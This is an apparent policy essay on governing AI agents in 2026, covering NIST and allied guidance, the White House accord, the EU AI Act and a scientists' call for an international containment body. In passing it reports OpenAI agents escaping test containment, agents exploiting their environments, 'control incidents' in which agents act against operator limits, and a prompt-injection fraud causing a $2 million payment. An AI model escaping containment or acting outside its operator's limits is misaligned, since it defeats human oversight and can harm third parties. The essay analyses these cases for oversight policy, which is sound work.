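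There is good evidence that changing who picks and pays the auditor helps. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories reduced their pollution.

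Pollution is easier to recheck than an AI company's safety practices, so the effect might be smaller for AI audits. Still, Illinois could adopt much of this design without a new source of money. Its Act already makes large developers share the cost of administering the law, and the state could add the auditors' fees to that charge. It could also assign the auditors itself. Developers would probably object to opening confidential systems to an auditor they hadn't chosen. The state could let each developer reject one candidate, for example because the auditor also works for a competitor, and still make the final choice.

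## Government guidance without legal force

The federal agencies that published advice on AI agents in 2026 can't fine anyone for ignoring it, whereas Illinois can fine an AI developer that skips its yearly audit. Much of the agencies' advice comes from NIST, the federal standards institute, which writes technical guidance but doesn't regulate companies. Ignoring NIST's advice can still hurt a company, because large customers, bank examiners and courts sometimes treat it as the measure of good practice.

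### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, mainly to get agents widely used. As NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* explains, companies may hold back if they can't trust agents or connect them to other systems. The initiative has three pillars:

1. Industry-led standards: NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry bodies can build on. It also wants the United States to lead in international standards bodies.
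2. Open protocols: NIST looks for obstacles that keep different companies' agents from working together. The National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source software, including agent protocols.
3. Research: NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and it develops security evaluations.

Under the first pillar, NIST brings industry together to write the standards. This is normal for NIST, because federal law has directed agencies since 1996 to use private bodies' standards where practical. In a November 2025 paper, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, had already urged policymakers to encourage industry-led standards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

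The third pillar may matter more to the company with the invoice agent. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists "consumer comparison" among the purposes of the security evaluations. If NIST tested OpenShell and its rivals against the same attacks and published the results, buyers would no longer have to rely on the vendors' own tests.

NIST began by asking the public for comments. A request for information, open until 9 March, covered threats to agents, technical safeguards and ways to assess them. A concept paper on agent identity and authorisation was open for comment until 2 April. A bank uses identity to establish which agent is calling, and authorisation to establish what that agent may do and for whom. If the invoice agent logs in with the finance manager's password, neither the bank nor anyone who reads the records after a bad payment can tell the agent from the manager.

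### What NIST had published by December

The initiative does not appear to have produced a finished standard by early December. NIST had started a series of blog posts on identity, and the second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), came out on 27 October.

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote that autumn's most detailed federal document on agents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), released on 16 October. The title uses "super intelligence" because President Trump had ordered agencies in September to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The document concerns AI agents of the kind companies already run.

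Its ten voluntary practices cover preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also suit deployers. Several address problems that occurred at OpenAI in July. The agencies advise developers to let agents communicate with one another only through intended channels, and to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. They also recommend a strict list of permitted network addresses, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Nvidia's OpenShell, released seven months earlier, works this way.

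The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around its operator's limits. Actions caused by a prompt injection don't count, because an attacker instructed them. If the invoice agent alters a purchase order without being told to, that could be a control incident. If OpenShell blocks the attempt, it may be a near-miss, which the agencies also want organisations to define and score. The $2 million payment that a fraudster triggered with hidden instructions would be neither. The agencies' distinction is reasonable because companies already have procedures for ordinary cyberattacks, but a deployer that counted only control incidents would leave out one of the most likely ways to lose money.

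ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the document builds on a NIST workshop in May and feedback from Task Group 8 of NIST's consortium, which works on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. The consortium appears to continue one that NIST founded in 2024 with more than 200 members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, universities and civil-society groups.

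*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece for TechRadar, argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The playbook's practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but a victim like Hugging Face can't insist on any of them. A reporting channel also helps only if the victim knows whose agents broke in, which is one reason the work on agent identity matters even to people who don't use agents.

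### Advice from five countries and from Singapore

Cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States had issued a broader guide on 1 May, as CISA (2026) announced. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is for companies that develop, sell or run agents. Singapore had already published the first version of its framework on 22 January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the country's digital ministry. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies and published the result as *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

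The three sets of authors give similar advice on the main controls:

| | NIST, NSA and CISA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the access that the intended task needs | The narrowest possible permissions, which agents can't change themselves | The minimum tools and data, and never more access than the person authorising the agent has |
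| Agent identity | The subject of NIST's separate paper and posts | A cryptographic identity for each agent, and no access for agents missing from a trusted registry | A unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department |
| Stopping an agent | Ways to block, contain or terminate it quickly, and a check of containment before it resumes | Live monitoring and interruption, with human approval before high-impact actions | Procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline, with human approval at significant checkpoints |
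| Keeping records | Collect, retain and analyse evidence of incidents | Comprehensive logs that agents can't write to, with human approval before anyone deletes them | Log actions and decisions, and record on whose behalf the agent acts |

They differ more on how much to entrust to agents. The five countries' agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. One of their examples is a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems and email. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and approves payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the payments. On a strict reading of this advice, the company should not let its invoice agent pay anyone unsupervised, even below $5,000.

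IMDA accepts more automation because it considers constant human oversight impractical at scale. It describes how the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review the action. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It takes no part in the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A payment to a new account belongs in the second or third group by these criteria, whatever its size, because the company may never get the money back.

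IMDA also recommends checking whether human approval works, for example by monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take. A finance manager who approves every payment within two seconds probably isn't reading them. IMDA's advice is good because the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught so few dangerous commands.

None of this guidance comes with a guarantee that it will work. The five countries' agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on their guide, much as Nvidia and Microsoft supply their software without a warranty. A deployer that follows both the guide and the vendor's instructions can still have to pay for the losses if its agent fails.

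### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies made their own promises at the White House in a one-page accord. The signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but didn't sign, so Microsoft, which makes the Agent Governance Toolkit, has no obligation under the accord, not even a moral one.

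The companies made four commitments. On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force, and the White House announced dates for them, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
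| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that oversees the controls | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

No court can enforce the US AI accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single test method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so different auditors could test different things.

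The FTC could still give the commitments some legal force, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has long used this power against firms that broke their own privacy promises. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC could probably treat the claim as deceptive. It would probably have a weaker case against a company that skipped a meeting it had only said it would "aim" to hold.

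The FTC is already investigating several leading AI companies. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony and documents, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The group is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is due to report within 120 days, which means by around the start of February 2027. The report may show whether the administration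 intends to rely on the accord alone.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

Government purchasing is the most direct way to make voluntary guidance binding. In 2015 NIST published security requirements for contractors that handle sensitive government information. NIST couldn't impose them on anyone, but the Defense Department wrote them into its contracts and told contractors to comply by the end of 2017. Penn State University agreed in 2024 to pay $1.25 million to settle claims that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in 15 defence and space contracts. The department could do the same with agents, for example by buying only those that run behind a monitored gateway. Vendors would probably then sell that version to other customers too, since maintaining two versions costs more.

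Banks face softer pressure to follow NIST's guidance. Federal examiners check whether a bank operates safely, and in 2015 the banking regulators gave banks a voluntary cybersecurity questionnaire that drew on NIST's cybersecurity framework. Under a 2021 rule, the regulators can't penalise a bank merely for departing from supervisory guidance, but an examiner can still ask how the bank would stop an agent that started making bad payments. The bank could defend its own method, but it is easier to show that it followed NIST's guidance, so over many examinations the voluntary method becomes the usual one.

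Guidance can help a court decide whether a company took reasonable care, even if most companies don't yet follow it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tugs carried radios, but they were cheap and the danger was well known. Guidance can also protect companies. Since 2018, an Ohio law has given companies that reasonably follow NIST's cybersecurity framework a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches.

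In a dispute over the $2 million payment, both sides could find support in the five countries' guide. The vendor would say that the customer gave a coding agent live bank credentials, against the guide's advice on least privilege. The customer would cite its advice that people should approve high-impact actions, and that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier makes that decision. The vendor could reply that the classifier is separate from the agent and that the guide recommends using a second agent to check tasks against policy.

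The guidance conflicts with some vendors' defaults. The agencies want systems to fail safely, with agents stopping and asking a person when a situation is uncertain. OpenShell's "audit" default and the Microsoft toolkit's treatment of misnamed fields can both let a payment go ahead instead. A customer who lost money through either default could cite the guidance in a claim against the vendor, although the vendor's disclaimer could still defeat the claim.

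Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a legal commentary, predicts that NIST's agent guidance will become a de facto standard. It also describes agent risk as already "a regulatory compliance obligation", which goes too far because NIST's initiative obliges nobody until a buyer, regulator or court relies on what it produces.

### What vendors gain by taking part

The law firm Pillsbury advises companies to take part in NIST's consultations if they want to shape the rules for agents. A vendor has good reason to do so, because guidance that describes what its product already does costs it nothing to follow, while competitors have to rebuild their products to comply. Large vendors can also spread the cost of compliance over more customers. If a guideline required tamper-proof logs that cost $2 million to develop, a vendor with 20,000 customers would spend $100 per customer, while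 one with 200 customers would spend $10,000.

Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that form a "moat" against competitors. Voluntary guidance can have the same effect once customers demand compliance with it, and it gets less public attention than a bill in Congress.

Vendors may also influence how guidance divides responsibility. IMDA's framework makes the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, accountable for what the agents do. Google, Tencent and Workday contributed case studies to it. Workday's concerns the responsibility of end users, and the company is defending a lawsuit over whether it can be liable for its software's decisions. The framework isn't one-sided, though, because it also advises deployers to settle responsibilities with their vendors.

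Vendors can still help write guidance, since NIST would struggle to describe how agents escape from tests without help from the companies whose agents have done so. The overlap between OpenShell and the October practices is weak evidence of vendor influence, because security engineers have recommended lists of permitted addresses for decades. Guidance can also appear quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, and IMDA revised its framework in four months. In a fair process, NIST would publish who proposed each recommendation and pay small firms and consumer groups to attend.

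### The June order to Anthropic

The federal government can also give orders. In June 2026 a federal directive restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone for 18 days.

The June order shows that a government can stop an AI system even when a vendor holds the technical infrastructure, though some people argue that this prevents governments from acting directly on AI. The government needed legal authority over one company but no software of its own. The order could take effect because Anthropic controls access to its models. A developer that had already let people download its model could not have switched off their copies, and Nvidia has the same difficulty with copies of OpenShell that companies have installed.

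The argument is much stronger for rules that apply to some users and not others. The government wanted to restrict foreign nationals but also cut off Americans. If a quarter of the users were foreign nationals, three people the government didn't mean to restrict lost access for every one it did. Filtering by internet address wouldn't have solved the problem, because an address shows at best where a user is, not their nationality. It would have cut off an American in Berlin but not a French engineer in Texas.

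The shutdown was also a correlated failure, this time caused by a government. Every company that relied on either model lost it at the same time, however carefully it had set its own controls. A company whose invoice agent used one of them had to switch to another model or go back to paying invoices by hand.

Agents make a nationality rule even harder to apply. An invoice agent may call the model overnight on behalf of a finance team from six countries. The vendor would have to know whose instructions the agent was following and attach that information to each request. IMDA notes that current systems struggle when one agent acts for several people with different permissions. Better standards for agent identity would therefore give governments more precise powers and help companies control their own agents.

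Anthropic had no way to check nationality either, so the episode is a poor argument for letting vendors decide who gets access. The government could have required a way to check nationality before restricting access. Congress did something similar in 1994, when it required telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order could tap calls, and authorised $500 million towards the cost. But in 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance. A database of AI users' passports would attract the same kind of attacker. It would be safer for a separate body to check each passport once and tell the vendor only whether that person may use the model.

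## Binding law in the European Union and the call for an international body

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that sells or uses AI in the EU, wherever the company is based. Unlike the voluntary guidance, it gives people a legal claim to human control over some AI systems. But the Act states its duties in general terms and leaves most of the technical detail to private standards committees. Those committees are late, and the EU has postponed the duties that depend on their standards.

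### How the Act divides the work

The Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts its name on it, must manage the risks, make human oversight possible and build in automatic logging. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and must normally keep the logs for at least six months. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

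The Act gives engineers little detail to build from. For example, it requires a high-risk system to record events but mostly leaves open which events and in what form. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write a standard. If the result is satisfactory, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the cited standard is presumed to comply, so an authority that disagrees has to show that the system breaks the law. NIST also relies on industry to write standards, but following those brings no such legal benefit.

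Providers may use another method if they can justify it, but few will want to. Most check their own compliance and sign a declaration without an outside auditor, so following the standard is their best defence if an authority later questions them. A high grade from Microsoft's automated compliance package would not create a presumption of conformity.

### From Article 14 to a stop button

Suppose a company uses an agent to read job applications, rank the applicants and send rejections. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design this agent so that people can effectively oversee it. The recruiter in charge must be able to understand the agent's limits and stay aware of her tendency to trust it too much. She must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar control that leaves it in a safe state.

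The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for measures that providers build into the system and others that they leave to the deployer. The draft standard meant to supply them, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. To be useful for the hiring agent, the standard would have to help an engineer decide how quickly the agent must stop, who must be able to stop it, and what counts as a safe stop halfway through a batch of rejections.

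Nvidia's Sentry can already cut an agent off from its model, and Microsoft's toolkit has a kill switch. But suppose the hiring agent sends 600 rejections an hour, and after 20 minutes the recruiter notices that it is rejecting everyone who took a career break. By then 200 people have received rejections. If another 50 messages are waiting in the email system, they will still go out after the agent is cut off from its model. A safe state would probably require cancelling those messages, and reversing the decisions requires a log of who was rejected and why.

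The 20 minutes matter far more here than the milliseconds Nvidia advertises. Overseers often miss an agent's mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, so requiring providers to measure how often people notice them would do more good than a standard that set a maximum stopping time.

The provider of the hiring agent is responsible for all this even if someone else supplied the button. The Act normally requires a component's supplier to agree in writing to give the provider the information and help it needs to comply. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, other than general-purpose models. OpenShell and Microsoft's toolkit are both free and open source, so a provider that builds its oversight on either of them has no right under this rule to demand help from Nvidia or Microsoft.

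### Which agents the Act covers

The Act was drafted before agents were common and doesn't mention them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act still covers them, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". According to MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, the Commission's first statements prompted questions about whether an agent always qualifies as an AI system.

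Some of the Act's rules already apply. It forbids harmful manipulation, and since August 2026 it has generally required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. A supplier disputing a bill with the invoice agent should therefore be able to tell that it is an AI system.

The high-risk duties cover much less. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for a system to qualify. It can be a regulated product that needs outside inspection, or a safety component of one, or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, credit and policing. The compliance-software company Modulos points out that the draft calls Annex III "an exhaustive list". Paying invoices isn't on it, so the law did not require a stop button for the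 agent that sent $2 million to a fraudster.

Classification depends on what the provider intends the system for, which is awkward for agents because vendors sell many of them as able to do almost anything. Under the European Commission's draft, an agent counts as high-risk if its vendor presents it as suitable for every kind of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Terms of service that forbid using the agent in hiring don't exempt it if the vendor's advertising shows it sorting CVs.

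A vendor can avoid the duties by clearly and consistently excluding such uses. If a customer then uses the agent to hire people anyway, the customer may have changed the system's intended purpose and taken on the provider's duties. A company with 12 employees could then be responsible for the technical documentation of an agent it rents by the month.

Splitting the work among several agents doesn't get around the rules either. The draft, as quoted by the AI governance company Enzai, extends the high-risk classification to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if together they serve a high-risk purpose. One agent that reads CVs, another that scores them and a third that writes the rejections would be a single high-risk system. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard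 expects national authorities to follow them.

The categories fit agents less well than the definitions do. The high-risk duties may not apply to an agent that can empty a bank account unsupervised, but they probably apply to one that ranks job applicants for a recruiter to consider. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas and only for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, which do not include the theft of $2 million from a company.

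Two proposals would instead look at what an agent does on its own. Interface sorts agents into five levels of autonomy and shifts liability from the user towards the developer as the user loses control, much as British law does with self-driving cars. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in a working paper, suggest a "traffic light" system that authorises an agent's tasks according to their risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. The second proposal would be simpler to enforce, since a payment or a dismissal is easier to identify than a level of autonomy, but legislators would still have to agree on the list.

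### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025, which their committee missed. The first of the main drafts, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. That month the two bodies adopted emergency measures, including giving the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts and allowing publication without the usual final vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026. Even if they meet that target, the Commission still has to assess each standard before citing it.

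According to datalawgy (2026), in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on high-risk classification, and published only a draft, on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version.

Companies were therefore about to face duties without the standards meant to explain them. The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, 16 months later than before, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, a year later than before.

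The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with these dates as a backstop. Legislators instead chose a "fixed timeline", as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) calls it. This was the better choice, because companies that send experts to the standards committee would have gained under the original proposal if its work was slow. The Commission can also write the technical rules itself if acceptable standards don't arrive.

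The delay may also let more systems avoid the duties, because the Act largely exempts those already on the market when the duties begin. These systems come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Agents are updated often, and OpenShell had seven updates in about five weeks. Providers and authorities are likely to disagree about which updates count as significant.

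### Private committees and questions of rights

Suppose the hiring agent wrongly rejects 8% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women. The Act requires providers to look for biases in their data and take appropriate measures against them, but it sets no numerical limit. If a standard accepts a gap of four percentage points, the committee has decided how much unequal treatment is tolerable. If it only tells providers to choose a limit and document it, the vendor decides. Legal scholars have criticised leaving such decisions to standards committees since the Commission first proposed the Act, arguing that committees of engineers are suited to deciding how thick a cable should be but have no mandate to balance people's rights.

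The committee's membership strengthens the objection. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that just over half of the 143 members it had identified came from companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten from civil society. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part, and the EU pays some of them to do so, but national standards bodies cast the votes. People whose employers sell the product can also attend years of technical meetings much more easily than others can.

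Some of this is hard to avoid, because the people who know how to stop an agent safely mostly work for companies that build agents. The presumption also covers only the AI Act's requirements, so a rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law whatever the standard allows. Governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard, but this power is more useful against a clause that is plainly too weak than against a number in an annex that nobody in Parliament has read.

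Until recently it was also hard to read the standards without buying them, because CEN's members sell them and claim copyright. In 2018 two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the sellers' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in letting people see the law that applies to them.

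The ruling helps the rejected applicant, who could ask for the standard on human oversight and check whether the recruiter's stop button meets it. But it concerned access on request, and didn't abolish copyright in standards or make every standard free online. It also gives her no influence over what the standard says, because she would be reading a finished text.

### What binding law adds, and what it costs

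Besides binding careless vendors, a law can protect people who aren't their customers. The rejected applicant has no contract with the agent's vendor and can't switch to a competitor, but under the Act she can complain to a national authority. Once the high-risk duties apply, she will generally also be entitled to an explanation of the agent's role in a decision that significantly affects her. She can also contest the rules themselves, through her representatives or in court, as the two nonprofits did, while no comparable procedure exists for Microsoft's trust scores.

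Opponents of regulation commonly object that it is slow, that officials lack expertise and that the rules will fit outdated technology. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, reject the claims that technology moves too quickly to regulate and that companies will regulate themselves.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the main high-risk duties will apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. But the EU can move quickly when it forbids a result that everyone recognises, which takes much less time than specifying good oversight of a hiring agent. The same Omnibus that delayed the high-risk duties banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to AKOS (2026), Slovenia's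 communications regulator, those bans apply from 2 December 2026, about four months after the Omnibus took effect.

The strongest objection at present is that governments lack expertise. The Commission has asked for outside bids to help it evaluate the safety and security of agents, which suggests that it can't yet do all of this itself. Observer warns that governments will write rules in a hurry after a serious incident, without the necessary knowledge. Hiring engineers now would be a better response than waiting, which makes rushed rules more likely.

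Article 14 was drafted with simpler systems in mind, but its wording has aged rather well, since a duty to make oversight effective still makes sense for an agent. Annex III has aged worse because it classifies systems by use, with little regard for how much they can do unsupervised.

### How company policies became a code of practice

The EU found a quicker way to write rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It started from what the developers were already doing.

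In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such policies. The companies chose the thresholds themselves, and nobody could penalise them for missing one.

The AI Act then required providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce that risk, and it called for a code of practice to explain how. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and the code came out in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires signatories to have a written framework with risk levels set in advance, much like the frameworks developers had already created for themselves. It adds duties that a company might not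 choose, such as giving the framework to the EU's AI Office, reporting serious incidents and, in many cases, using outside evaluators. The rules also cover agents. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it has systemic risk, and that the code asks developers to consider how people will use the model in agents.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still meet the duties in the Act and show how it does so. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach those duties. By then, a practice that one company adopted in 2023 had become part of the usual way to comply with a binding law.

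This was quick, and the rules probably work better because they had already been tried. It also means companies influenced the law before drafting began. Like the Illinois law, the code largely lets each developer decide which risks are acceptable. A group that started from the interests of outsiders such as Hugging Face might have begun with a minimum standard of containment.

The value of binding law became clearer in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. In earlier versions, the company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April 2025, OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

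A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead, and the world may be no safer. But people outside Anthropic had cited the pledge for more than two years as evidence that the company would restrain itself. Anthropic did not need their consent to withdraw it, and customers, competitors and governments found out once it was done.

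A signatory to the code can also revise its framework, but it has to explain the changes to the AI Office. Signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic has therefore dropped its own pledge but remains under a similar European commitment, whose criteria it largely writes itself. It could also stop following the code, but it would still have to comply with the Act, which only the EU's legislators can repeal. Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge also supports having a law, because a rule that binds every developer doesn't require any of them to stop alone.

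### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026 around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards. Bengio had chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU code's safety chapter. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026) ("Warning from the pioneers of artificial intelligence") sets out the letter's three recommendations:

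1. Organisations should immediately adopt high-assurance containment for models capable of cyberattacks.
2. Governments should create an international body, with AI and security experts, to set standards for running such models safely when they are connected to the internet.
3. Organisations should report containment failures to this body and, in time, to the public.

For now, the signatories consider it safest to cut these models off from outside networks. That could work for a test like OpenAI's in July, but not for an agent whose job is to contact a bank. For connected models, the signatories propose basing a model's freedom to act on how well people can predict whether its actions will cause a security breach. The principle is sensible, but nobody can yet measure that ability well, and most of the new body's work would be turning the principle into a standard.

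Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the letter. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports his view that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter as calling some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". LeCun and the signatories therefore disagree less about what went wrong in July than about whether companies will fix it without being forced to. OpenAI's agents escaped even though the company had strong reasons to contain them and the skill to do it, which supports the signatories' position.

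The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. This is doubtful for the incidents that prompted the letter, because they happened during testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Commission says the duties for systemic-risk models apply from the start of a large training run, and the code's signatories have accepted this. But no court has confirmed it, least of all for a model that a company never releases in Europe.

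### The meeting on 15 December

The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December. The meeting can't adopt binding rules. According to Biometric Update, it is meant to build support ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

Several proposals are pending. In September, 22 leaders, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and the European Commission, signed a call for mandatory testing before release and for work towards an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Singapore then proposed a UN convention. Its foreign minister suggested the International Telecommunication Union as a model for the technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification. In November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing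 AI risks, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

The main obstacle is that the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign the September call. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump used his speech there to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. His government had also opposed the UN's scientific panel on AI, although the panel only writes reports. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against.

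The other governments don't agree among themselves either. A Russian resolution on governing AI passed in committee this autumn by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* ("Deputy envoy to the UN"). The resolution calls for respecting human rights throughout an AI system's life, language broad enough to win a majority without settling who may inspect a laboratory. Its co-sponsors included Belarus and North Korea.

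The comparison with the IAEA also has limits. Its inspectors can count and seal nuclear material, but a company can copy a model in minutes. Inspectors could more easily track the large data centres that developers need to train the most capable models. If an AI body referred serious violations to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does, the United States or China could veto any action.

A smaller group of countries could start without them. Just before the letter appeared, the Trump administration stopped blocking American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, so cooperation on testing is possible even with a government that rejects a global body. The 22 leaders could also agree on one containment standard and require any company selling advanced models in their countries to meet it, as the EU does with the AI Act. American developers would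 then have to comply or give up those markets. This would work better for products than for experiments, since a developer could still test an unreleased model in California with any containment it chose.
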